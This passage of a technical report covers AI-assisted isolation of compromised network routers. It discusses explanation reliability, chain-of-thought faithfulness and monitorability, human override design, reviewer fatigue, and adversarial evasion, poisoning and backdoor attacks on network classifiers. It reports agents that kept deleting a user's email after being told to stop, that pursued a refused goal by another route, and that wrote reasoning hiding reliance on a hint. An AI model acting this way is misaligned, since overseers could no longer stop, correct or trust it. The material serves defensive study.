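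A model may also rely on shortcuts that its extracted decision tree does not show. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes efforts to collect better training data and remove the shortcuts that Trustee found. The resulting models appeared to be free of them, but the researchers could not guarantee it. LIME and SHAP, which explain individual predictions, had also identified the time-to-live field as important in an earlier version, but this did not establish that the model depended on it.

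*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2019) reports that decision trees performed about as well as the larger learned control policies they were derived from, so an operator could sometimes run the tree itself, and the explanation would then match the decision exactly. But a tree can't faithfully capture a policy that has an internal memory, because the tree doesn't receive the contents of that memory as input.

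### Choosing the explanation you want

Anyone who produces an explanation can choose the comparison point, which gives them some freedom to search for a convenient one. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) used simulated workplace logs to measure how much such choices matter for language models trained to detect employees who misuse their access. These models score how unusual each day of logged activity is. An explanation names internal features (patterns of activity inside the model) that are stronger on days of misuse.

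To test an explanation, Angdembay removed its features and measured the change in how well the model predicted the employee's behaviour. Almost any edit might affect the model, so the test needs a control, an edit as similar as possible to the removal that leaves those features intact. The two standard ways to measure similarity select different controls. Angdembay calculated how far the measure would have to move from one towards the other before the explanation's apparent effect vanished. In 33 of 34 runs across seven language models, it was at most 18% of the distance. Actually moving the measure that far removed at least 58% of the effect or reversed it.

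A more basic problem was that the scores partly reflected who the employee was. When Angdembay scored only the record of behaviour and left out predictions of profile details such as the employee's role, the detector became better at distinguishing an employee's days of misuse from that person's normal days. Its ranking score rose from 0.684 to 0.851, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A router classifier could have the same fault and give the only branch with a warehouse a high score every night because it is unlike the other branches.

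Angdembay recommends that auditors fix the similarity measure in advance, report how fragile the result is, and disclose whom they used for comparison. The same rules would suit router explanations, because an operator that chooses its Shapley version after a disputed isolation can try all eight and show the branch's owner the one that makes the operator look best.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

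In the largest of these user studies, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who judged financial and other risk cases with or without Shapley explanations. None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, but several made people more confident, and the version with the largest effect raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%. An explanation could therefore make an engineer more likely to approve a wrong isolation without hesitation. Common technical measures of explanation quality also did not predict which explanations people found clear.

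The cases did not involve network alarms, where the results might be different. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) had 13 people who were not security analysts classify network intrusions. An assistant suggested which information to look at and used SHAP to present evidence for and against each type of intrusion, without recommending an answer. When it made all its suggestions at once, accuracy rose by 21.1% and the task took 24% less time. Results were mixed when the assistant and the user exchanged suggestions over several rounds. The study can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of better-chosen information, but withholding the recommendation is promising because it leaves the user to weigh the evidence.

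The format of an explanation also seems to matter. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared how security practitioners performed when given written reasons, confidence displays, counterfactuals or combinations of these. It found that the style of explanation affected their accuracy, their mental workload and how well their trust matched the system's reliability.

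Other evidence on intrusion detection is limited. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement* (2026) relied on self-reports from 15 participants. *PROVEX* (2025) explains alerts from a detector that tracks activity on computers, but it had not yet been tested with analysts or checked for whether its explanations stay the same from run to run. *Explainable AI for autonomous management in 5G/6G networks* (Fentazi and Ksentini, 2025) sets out a research programme for self-managing mobile networks but reports no measured results. An operator that adds explanations to its isolation alerts should therefore test them with its own engineers, including on alerts it knows are wrong.

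### Reasons written by language models

A language-model agent can explain in plain English why it isolated a device. It may write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought, or give its reasons afterwards. Either way, the explanation may not reflect what produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it does.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, propose four criteria:

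- **Causal relevance.** Changing a stated step can change the answer.
- **Causal dependence.** The answer really rests on the stated steps.
- **Completeness.** The text leaves out no decisive factor.
- **Soundness.** The steps follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logic.

Researchers test the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning by removing or altering it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists the usual methods, which include asking for the answer without any reasoning, inserting mistakes into the reasoning, and replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the reasoning.

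In another test, researchers add a suggested answer to the question and check whether a model that uses this hint mentions it in its written reasoning. Barez and colleagues cite results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models were well behind the leading ones by late 2026, and hint tests can overstate the problem. In one case, a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and wrote a derivation that ended in 4. Researchers traced its internal calculations and found that it had worked backwards from the hint.

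The same could happen with the branch router. If an engineer has typed "looks hacked to me" in the trouble ticket, the agent might recommend isolating the router because of that remark and then justify the recommendation with a careful discussion of login records.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach an answer, and that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on one. A capable agent probably needs written reasoning least for routine alarms, so the reasons it gives for them may have little to do with how it decided. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that some advances help models solve problems without written reasoning, while some training makes them better at controlling what they write. OpenAI therefore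 expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

A correct answer doesn't show that the model's stated reasons were genuine. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers. Less faithful answers tended to be more uncertain, though, so uncertainty might help an auditor choose which cases to examine first.

The agent's written reasoning is still worth reading. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that it can reveal an intention to misbehave, even though some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. An auditor should take it very seriously if an agent writes that it will isolate the router to hide its own earlier mistake, but should give much less weight to an innocent-looking explanation.

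### Queries and results as evidence

A record of what the agent looked up is stronger evidence than its account of why it acted. Bilal and colleagues treat this record, the evidence trace, as a main output of the agent. People can use it to judge whether the agent's queries distinguished between the possible causes and whether the results justified the action.

Suppose the agent writes, "No contractor was due at the branch, so the login is suspicious." The trace shows that it searched the ticketing system for that branch at 02:12 and found nothing. The auditor repeats the search, then tries a wider one and finds the visit filed under a neighbouring branch. The agent's explanation reflected what it had found, but its search was too narrow. The auditor could discover this without knowing how the model works internally, and another auditor could repeat the check. Without the trace, the auditor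 could only have judged whether the explanation sounded convincing.

The trace does not prove that the results influenced the decision, since an agent can run sensible queries and ignore the answers. The auditor can test this by changing the factor the agent called decisive. *Position* (2026) describes this approach for written reasoning in general. For the router, the auditor could run the agent 20 times with the contractor's visit in the search results and 20 times without it. If the agent recommends isolation about equally often in both sets, the visit's absence from the results was probably not the reason. The test needs repeated runs because the agent's output varies. It reveals little about the original decision if the supplier has since changed the model.

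### Is it enough to test behaviour?

An operator could reasonably argue for testing the classifier instead of explaining its decisions. The test with 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks proved that the classifier was unreliable, and it didn't require a decision tree. Explanations can be unstable, and in the fraud study they made people more confident but no more accurate. On this view, the operator should spend its money on varied, realistic tests and judge the classifier by how many intrusions it misses and how many healthy routers it flags.

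A classifier that fails its tests should be rejected even if its explanation is plausible, but an explanation can help researchers find the right test. The standard tests had missed the problem. All nine models in Willinger and colleagues' review had excellent scores because their test data came from the same source as their training data and had the same flaws. The Heartbleed tree drew the researchers' attention to reply sizes and timing, which led them to the open connections and then to the test that the classifier failed. Without the tree, they could have varied hundreds of other details first.

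Another response to unreliable explanations is to use only models that people can understand directly. Willinger and colleagues agree with much of the reasoning but object that, for many networking problems, even experts can't agree on which features matter. They prefer to let a complex model search for patterns and have experts inspect a decision tree extracted from it. This seems sensible for finding new signs of intrusion. For the narrower decision to isolate a router, an operator should try a small tree first and use a more complex model only if it performs clearly better on data from branches not used in training.

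## When can a person stop or reverse a decision, and how well does that work?

An engineer who concludes from the evidence that the branch router is healthy still has to stop or undo the isolation. The override options depend on timing and differ in what happens if nobody responds.

| Form of override | If nobody responds | Suits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Nothing changes | Harmful or irreversible actions that can wait | An engineer approves isolating the branch router |
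| Veto window | The action goes ahead | Reversible actions that can wait a few minutes | Software announces that it will block a guest access point in five minutes |
| Pause | Software keeps acting | Maintenance, or doubts about a new model | An engineer suspends all changes but keeps the alarms |
| Emergency stop | Software keeps acting | Software that is doing damage | An engineer shuts the agent down |
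| Reversal afterwards | The change stays | Fast, reversible actions | An engineer reconnects the branch |

A radio controller that acts every 100 milliseconds is too fast for an operator to approve each action, so the operator can only pause it, stop it or reverse its changes. Erasing a router's storage, by contrast, should always wait for approval, because it destroys the evidence of how an intruder got in and rarely has to happen within minutes.

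It is harder to choose the right kind of human control for isolation. Software can lift the block in seconds, but the branch can't recover the sales it lost in the meantime. If the software waits for approval instead, an intruder may copy files, which the company can't undo. A veto window seems like a good compromise if it gives people enough time to respond. In the example decision record, the engineer on call approved the isolation 2 minutes and 10 seconds after the flag, which would have been too late to veto it under a one-minute window.

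In Smith and Pai's draft, only high-risk actions wait for a person by default. They rate switching an interface on or off as medium risk, for example, and changing a routing cost as high risk. This ranking is wrong for a branch with a single link, because switching off that link's interface disconnects everybody there. Operators should put such interfaces on the list of protected targets.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) catalogues approval systems that let the reviewer edit an action before approving it, instead of only accepting or rejecting it. For example, an engineer could keep the payment terminals online and isolate everything else.

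A refusal has to cover the purpose of an action as well as the particular command. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, one interviewee refused several requests and then watched the agent continue by another method. A network agent refused permission to install an access list might propose shutting down the link instead. Smith and Pai bar an agent from retrying the same repair after it has handed the problem to a person, but a different repair with the same effect could still be allowed. It would be safer to store the refusal as a rule about the effect, such as "do not disconnect this branch before 07:00", and have the admission checks enforce it.

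### Changes that undo themselves

*Network Configuration Protocol (NETCONF)* (Enns et al., 2011) specifies an optional feature called confirmed commit, in which a device reverses a configuration change unless somebody confirms it in time.

1. The engineer's software locks the device's candidate configuration, a draft that has no effect on traffic, and edits it.
2. The software sends a commit marked "confirmed". The device puts the draft into force and starts a timer, which runs for 600 seconds unless the software chooses another value.
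3. The engineer or the software checks that the device is still reachable and working.
4. If all is well, the software sends a second, ordinary commit, and the change stays. Some devices keep a separate start-up configuration, and the software must copy the change there too.
5. If the second commit doesn't arrive in time, the device restores the old configuration.

The device also restores the old configuration if the session that made the change ends or the device reboots before the change is confirmed. An engineer who spots a mistake can reverse the change at once by cancelling the commit. Unless the configuration is locked, the reversal can also remove changes that somebody else made in the meantime.

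Automatically reversing unconfirmed changes protects well against lockouts. If the isolation commands cut the management connection by mistake, the confirmation can't arrive, so the device restores its earlier configuration and nobody has to drive to the branch.

A rollback timer is less suited to checking whether the isolation was right. If software sends the confirmation after a connectivity test, no person has reviewed the decision. If a person has to send it but is asleep, the device reconnects the intruder after ten minutes. An operator could combine a two-minute timer that software confirms with a separate, longer deadline for an engineer's review.

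If the software installs the block on the compromised router itself, an intruder may also be able to trigger the reversal and remove the block by rebooting the router. A change can carry a "persist" token, which keeps it in effect after the session ends and lets another session confirm it. The original text still required the device to reverse such a change after a reboot, but a correction in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* lets the device continue with it. Two devices that follow the corrected standard may behave differently, so the operator has to test its own device models. Installing the block at the head-office end avoids most of this problem.

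### Access that survives the change

A person can override a decision only if they can reach the equipment, and the worst failures cut the usual connection. An out-of-band connection, such as a mobile modem attached to the branch router's maintenance port, provides another way in.

The separate path is useless if it depends on something that fails with the main network. The modem should use a different telecom operator from the branch's main line. The engineer's login must work without the head-office password server, and the engineer needs the router's IP address in case the name service is down. Rogers and Facebook both discovered such dependencies during their outages. The convincing test is to disconnect the main network on purpose and see whether an engineer can still reach a router and reverse a change.

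A maintenance connection gives intruders another way in, so it should accept only the repair team's credentials and record every session somewhere the router can't alter.

### Stop controls and degradation levels

Smith and Pai require at least four controls, which must work independently of each other and of the agent's main program:

- *Emergency stop* shuts the agent down completely.
- *Pause* stops all repairs, while monitoring and alerts continue.
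- *Configuration reload* changes limits and permitted actions without a restart.
- *Baseline refresh* resets the agent's picture of normal behaviour after a planned change.

The agent must not delay a stop, attach conditions to it or ask for confirmation. The stop therefore has to be a control outside the model. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when she told it to stop. An operating-system signal that kills the process doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

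The draft does not specify what should happen to a half-finished change. If the agent has made an unconfirmed commit without a persist token, killing the agent ends its session and the device reverses the change. An engineer who stops a misbehaving agent could therefore accidentally reconnect the branch router. The operator should decide beforehand whether "stop" means freezing the network as it is or undoing the latest change. The operator should also add a single control for all its agents, because the draft describes controls for one agent and stopping 5,000 individually would take too long.

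If an engineer uses baseline refresh while an undetected intruder is active, the agent will learn the intruder's traffic as normal.

The draft also recommends five degradation levels, which reduce the agent's powers when one of its own components fails. The last column of the table, added for this report, shows how an attacker might cause each failure.

| Level | Failure | What the agent may still do | How an attacker might cause it |
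|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Everything the operator allows | |
| 1 | It cannot reach the AI service | Monitor, detect and alert | Flood or block the route to the service |
| 2 | It cannot deliver notifications | Monitor, detect and log | Cut the connections to email and ticketing |
| 3 | It cannot write to the audit trail | Log locally | Fill the disk |
| 4 | It cannot collect telemetry | Shut down safely | Stop the router's reports |

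The agent may make repairs only at Level 0.

### Should the defence stop when nobody is reachable?

A separate rule in the draft allows the agent only to monitor if it can't reach an operator through any of its notification channels. Smith and Pai reason that a person who doesn't know about a repair can't step in when it goes wrong. They also argue that a missed repair generally does less harm than a wrong one.

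This is sound for ordinary faults, which generally don't get worse because the agent is waiting. An intruder, however, benefits from the delay and can cause it. Someone who controls the branch router could block its path to the AI service, wait for the agent to drop to Level 1, and then move on to head office. The draft's security section covers forged AI responses, prompt injection and tampering with the audit trail, but it doesn't discuss an attacker who cuts the channels.

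The rule is also weaker than it sounds, because it checks only that the channel works, not that a person is reachable. A log server that accepts a message at 02:14 counts as a working channel even if nobody will read the message until morning. An operator that wants a person to be reachable should require the on-call engineer to acknowledge the alert.

The IETF's *Distributed Denial-of-Service Open Threat Signaling (DOTS) Signal Channel Specification*, a standard for defending against floods of hostile traffic, takes the opposite approach. It lets a network under attack ask a protection service to filter its traffic. The network can also send a request in advance with the setting "trigger-mitigation" turned off. The service stores that request and acts on it only if the network's regular heartbeat messages stop, so cutting the channel switches the defence on. Each request lapses at the end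 of its lifetime unless the network renews it, and the recommended lifetime is 3,600 seconds. The service can refuse requests for indefinite protection.

An operator could prepare a similar containment rule for the branch. An engineer would approve the following in advance:

- **Action:** a fixed access list at the head-office end, which leaves the repair connection and emergency calls working.
- **Trigger:** a high score, supporting evidence from a source that the router doesn't control, and no acknowledgement from the engineer on call within five minutes.
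- **Limit:** three branches an hour across the whole network.
- **Expiry:** 60 minutes, after which only a person can renew it.

The trigger needs the supporting evidence because a lost connection usually results from an ordinary fault rather than an attack. If a lost connection were enough on its own, a fault at head office could isolate every branch, and an attacker could take a branch offline by interrupting its heartbeat. Isolating a branch by mistake would also do more harm than a mistake under DOTS, which aims to remove hostile traffic and let the rest through.

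How strong the evidence for isolation must be depends on the damage an intruder would do and the harm of losing service. Let *p* be the probability that the flag is right, *D* the damage an intruder would do in the hour, and *C* the harm from an hour without service. Isolation causes *C* whether or not there is an intruder, so it is worthwhile only if *pD* > *C*. The invented example of 5,000 routers has 360 false flags for each true one, so *D* would have to exceed 361 times *C*. If the second source raises *p* to one half, *D* only has to exceed twice *C*. This assumes isolation prevents all the damage, which is optimistic.

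The expiry limits the harm from a wrong isolation, but an intruder can wait until the block ends. The system could instead switch to a milder block after an hour, for example one that allows only payment traffic. All of this is based on reasoning about the design. The DOTS specification shows that engineers can standardise such a fallback, but it doesn't measure how often the fallback helps.

### The review load

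Human review also needs enough people. Suppose a classifier examines 1,000,000 network flows a day, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are malicious. It detects 99% of the malicious flows and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

- True alerts: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990
- False alerts: 999,000 × 0.005 = 4,995
- Total: 5,985 alerts, of which 16.5% are real

At two minutes each, these alerts take about 200 hours to review, enough to fill an eight-hour shift for 25 people working without a break. A perfect detection rate would hardly change this workload, since it would add only ten alerts. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the total to 1,989 alerts and the review time to 66 hours, which would still require more than eight people.

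Real conditions can be much worse. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* cites measurements from one large security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. At two minutes an alert, analysts there would spend about 333 hours reviewing alerts for each one linked to a real attack.

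The SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) calculates that a mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts to give each one ten minutes. It reports that two-thirds of SOC teams can't keep up and that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. A survey of 1,450 security professionals by the vendor Vectra AI found that 63% of alerts went unaddressed, according to Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise*. A vendor also sponsored the SANS paper, so the exact numbers are somewhat suspect.

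Having a language model read the alerts first can shorten the analysts' review, but it can also hide real attacks from them. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a model closed about 90% of false alerts. It also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that gave it evidence of an attack, which removed 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks from the analysts' queue entirely. At the same rates, reviewing the 5,985 alerts above would take 32 to 38 hours instead of 200, but analysts would never see about 350 to 520 of the 990 real alerts.

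Better-designed screening can miss far fewer attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) found that models missed attacks mostly because they had not retrieved enough evidence, and that a model reviewing its own work in the same context sometimes introduced new errors. The researchers then made the model state a thesis, had it reviewed in a separate context, and required stronger evidence before closing an alert. The share of attacks missed fell from 40.4% to 3.1% on their benchmark. The researchers still recommend human review for high-impact decisions, which surely include isolating a branch.

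People can also make the decisions themselves and let software set the order in which they review cases. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails users report as phishing. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many true positives per minute as a control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. Microsoft ran this trial of its own product. Judging an email also takes much less context than deciding on an isolation.

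### How carefully do people review?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it. It could lead the engineer on call to approve a wrong isolation, or to ignore an intruder because the software raised no alarm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort and when they viewed AI favourably. An approval screen that requires one click to accept but a completed form to reject therefore makes mistakes more likely.

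Automation bias seems weaker among experts doing familiar work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks from their own field. Three of the nine also did so, and they found much weaker effects than the other six. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts assessed tissue images with AI advice. They abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong suggestion in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%) and corrected their own mistake in 29. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

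Human review works much worse for AI agents' permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with fatigue.

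People and the classifier made overlapping mistakes. More than a thousand testers caught only 6 commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring both to approve a command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, a small gain for the effort involved.

These numbers may not apply directly to network engineers. Anthropic was testing its own product and was about to make automatic review the default. The testers had little to lose in a test environment, whereas an engineer who cuts off a branch has to answer for it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

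In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's requests. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably safe. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of human review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request contained too little information to judge; some reports involved both. Requests typically showed a command but not its effect on the files.

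*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) argues that commercial agents make users choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they can barely control. Security analysts may prefer the extremes. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts and found that they wanted tasks to be either entirely human or fully automated, with little desire for anything in between. Veto windows and shared decisions fall in between, so an operator may have to persuade its engineers to use them properly.

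### Does automation erode the skill to override it?

Lisanne Bainbridge's classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argues that automation takes over routine work and leaves people the rare, difficult cases, for which they get little practice. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) quotes her warning that automated systems monitored by former manual operators "are riding on their skills", which later generations may not have. Somebody who has only ever clicked "approve" may miss a bad proposal that an engineer who has isolated dozens of routers by hand would probably recognise.

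Some recent evidence suggests that relying on AI weakens people's skills, but it is limited. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses an observational study of doctors who look for growths in the bowel. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, their detection rate in procedures without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of performance did not fall significantly. *Brainrot* (2026) cites an experiment with 52 novice software engineers in which those with AI help understood the code less well and were worse at debugging, especially if they used the help passively. This experiment concerns how people learn a skill, which in ten years may matter more for operators than whether experienced staff lose theirs.

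### Which remedies have researchers tested?

A popular proposal is to ask people for fewer but more consequential approvals. An engineer would approve one plan covering the isolation, the rerouting and the call to the branch manager, instead of a dozen separate commands. Anthropic's usage data offer some support, since users reject 39% of the agent's plans and only 3% of its individual requests. People evidently engage more with plans, but they may reject one because they prefer a different approach, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they are better at catching dangerous ones.

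Yan's experiment is a more direct test, and its results are discouraging. The 113 participants, none of whom had a software background, supervised a simulated assistant that attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task.

| Design | Average requests per person | Share of the 7 excessive actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 10.0 | 46.1% |
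| The user sets standing rules beforehand | 10.9 | 66.8% |

Participants who received ten requests instead of 18 were no better at refusing the seven excessive actions, although all seven were among the ten. The standing rules did worst, blocking 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action. Participants had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually said yes when asked. However, 18 requests may be too few to cause fatigue, and Anthropic's sharpest decline came after 50. Reducing the number of requests could still help a busy SOC, but it probably won't be enough.

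*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stronger warnings or a second confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. This sounds reasonable, but it is based on what practitioners reported and has not been tested.

Researchers have only partly tested showing independent evidence beside the proposal. In the ContextBuddy experiment, people who saw evidence without a recommendation became more accurate, but they were not analysts. The study of SOC agents found that a separate review context helped a language model. Neither study tested an engineer reviewing a proposed isolation. For the branch router, the screen could show the backup link's last test and the ticketing system's record of the contractor's visit, both fetched by a program that doesn't depend on the agent. The screen should also state the effect in plain words, such as "41 people lose their telephones until somebody reverses this".

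Drills have the least direct evidence. Cloudflare has rehearsed emergency access with its staff, but there appears to be no public test of whether drills make people better at overriding a learning component. The nearest result comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. When an AI system gave wrong advice on easy identification tasks, the West Point group's odds of following it were about 61% lower, after adjusting for age, sex, attitudes to AI and performance in practice rounds. This might be due to military training or to how the academy selects its students.

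An operator could run its own test by occasionally planting a wrong isolation proposal, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and automatically blocking it if the engineer approves. An engineer who receives one planted proposal a month and catches 6 of 12 in a year could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 21% to 79%, so the operator would need to pool results from many engineers to tell whether human approval was protecting the branch.

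## How are network classifiers and control policies attacked, and what protects them?

An engineer who reviews a proposed isolation starts from the classifier's score, which an intruder in the branch router has good reason to manipulate. An attacker could make a compromised router look healthy, or make a healthy one look compromised so that the operator's own defences cut off the branch. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models an attacker with both aims, who imitates normal activity either to delay detection or to trigger a false response.

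### What the attacker can touch

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out a common vocabulary for these attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, published by the US standards agency NIST. An integrity attack makes a model give the answer the attacker wants. An availability attack stops others from getting timely, reliable results, for example by sending inputs that take unusually long to process. A privacy attack extracts information about the model or its training data, such as which servers each branch normally contacts.

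The taxonomy also classifies attacks by what the attacker controls. The table applies this classification to the branch router. "Test data" means the inputs a finished model receives in use.

| What the attacker can touch | NIST's term for the ability | Attack | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own traffic | Control of test data | Evasion | The intruder copies files slowly enough to look like a nightly backup |
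| The telemetry store | Control of test data | Evasion | Someone lowers the router's count of unfamiliar logins |
| Training data | Control of training data | Data poisoning | The intruder's connections end up among the examples of normal traffic |
| Model updates | Control of the model | Model poisoning | One site sends a corrupted update to a model that many sites train together |
| A neighbouring application | Query access, sometimes with control of test data | Copying the model, then evasion | An energy-saving application reads the classifier's results and alters its inputs |

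Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they know everything about the model, including its training data. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing about how it was built and can at most send it inputs and see the results. White-box tests show the worst case, while black-box tests are closer to what most outsiders could do.

### Evasion in real traffic

An evasion attack changes the inputs to a trained model so that it decides wrongly. If x is the original input, f the classifier and δ the attacker's change, the attack succeeds when

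f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer y, so the condition becomes f(x + δ) = y.

This definition suits images, where an attacker can alter any pixel and a small ε keeps the change invisible. Traffic allows fewer changes. A packet has to stay valid, or the next device drops it. Adding packets raises the packet count, the total bytes and often the duration, so the attacker can't set each feature separately. The altered traffic must also still achieve the attacker's goal. An intruder who copies 40 gigabytes at 100 megabits a second needs about 53 minutes. At 1 megabit a second, the copying might look ordinary, but it would take almost four days.

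A better definition for networks therefore starts from the traffic t. If φ(t) is the features that the software calculates from t, the attacker looks for other traffic t′ that still serves their purpose but changes the output, so that f(φ(t′)) ≠ f(φ(t)). The change need not be small, because nobody inspects packets by eye. To evade the Heartbleed detector that Jacobs and colleagues tested, an attacker only had to close the connection.

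### Experiments on radio controllers

In O-RAN, applications from different suppliers share a store of telemetry. A malicious application with write access can alter the data that another application reads without changing any traffic, so most of the limits above no longer apply. O-RAN requires certificates and access rules for applications, but Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) point out in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* that a signed application can still contain hidden malicious code, that operators may grant it too much access, and that most controllers don't monitor its behaviour after installation.

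The researchers attacked two applications. One, an xApp, detected interference from a jammer on a working 4G/5G testbed. The other, an rApp, switched extra radio cells on and off to save power, and was tested using an emulator and 40 days of data from a city's mobile network. The attacker could read each application's inputs and decisions and alter the inputs, but knew nothing about the model's design. The researchers trained a stand-in to imitate each model and used it to find one fixed change that would mislead the original model on many different inputs.

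| Largest allowed change, ε | Interference xApp: correct decisions | Power-saving rApp: attacker's chosen wrong action | Power-saving rApp: any wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.4% | 1.2% | 7.5% |
| 0.1 | 98.8% | 14.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.2 | 89.2% | 11.4% | 34.6% |
| 0.3 | 74.5% | 20.9% | 49.8% |
| 0.5 | 37.3% | 68.8% | 90.0% |

(The figures are for the stand-in that worked best at the largest change.)

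At the largest change, the interference xApp was less accurate than random guessing. It stopped detecting the jammer, so the network kept a fixed transmission setting when it should have adapted. Throughput fell and errors rose. In the emulator, the attack switched off two of six extra cells at a busy time. Their users crowded onto the remaining coverage cell, and throughput dropped suddenly.

The small changes had much less effect. If the inputs run from 0 to 1, as they usually do for images, a limit of 0.5 lets the attacker shift a value by half its range, which a simple check on the stored data might detect. An application with write access could also just store false readings. The experiment is therefore as much a test of access rights as of the models' weakness.

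The controller has to act within one second, which gave the xApp some protection against attacks that calculate a separate change for each input. With the larger stand-in, that calculation took up to 4 seconds, so the attack would have missed 87.5% of the inputs. The fixed change avoided this delay because the attacker had prepared it beforehand.

Research on O-RAN has concentrated on attacks of this kind. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (Villa, Guerra and colleagues, 2026) maps 32 attacks from 18 papers, only 7 of which targeted anything other than the near-real-time controller and its xApps. Villa, Guerra and colleagues found no experimental studies of the central management system or the cloud platform beneath it, probably because realistic versions are hard to build in a laboratory. They want researchers to move on from "redundant ML adversarial examples".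 Their other findings support this. Memory errors accounted for 11 of the 21 weaknesses they linked to known O-RAN software flaws, and an attacker who can take over the controller through an ordinary bug does not need to fool its classifier.

### Poisoning

A poisoning attack corrupts training data or updates so that the resulting model behaves wrongly. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first examples to attacks in 2006 on software that learned to recognise computer worms and in 2008 on software that learned to recognise spam.

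Some poisoning lowers a model's accuracy everywhere, which ordinary tests should reveal. Targeted poisoning affects only a few chosen cases. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a pattern that the attacker planted during training. A classifier with a backdoor could pass every accuracy test and still ignore any intruder whose traffic carries the pattern. Relabelling suspicious examples doesn't always help, because "clean-label" attacks need no false labels.

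Federated learning gives attackers another way to poison a model. Each site trains on its own data and sends only a model update to a central server, which combines the updates. This keeps each site's traffic private, but the server can't inspect the data behind an update. Suppose ten sites each send a new value for one of the model's settings. Nine honest sites send +1 and a malicious one sends −19. The average is −1, so one site has reversed the result. The median is still +1, which is why some servers combine updates with medians or discard extreme ones. However, an honest site may also send unusual updates, for example because it is the only one with a warehouse, and if the server discards them, the model will perform poorly for that site.

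Continual retraining creates a similar risk even when the attacker has no access to the server, because the model can learn an intruder's traffic as normal, as it can when a baseline is refreshed at the wrong time. Engineers' decisions can also poison the training data. If a tired engineer wrongly closes an alert, it may be reused as a training example labelled "harmless", making the next model more likely to miss the same intruder.

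### Deceiving a defender that learns by trial and error

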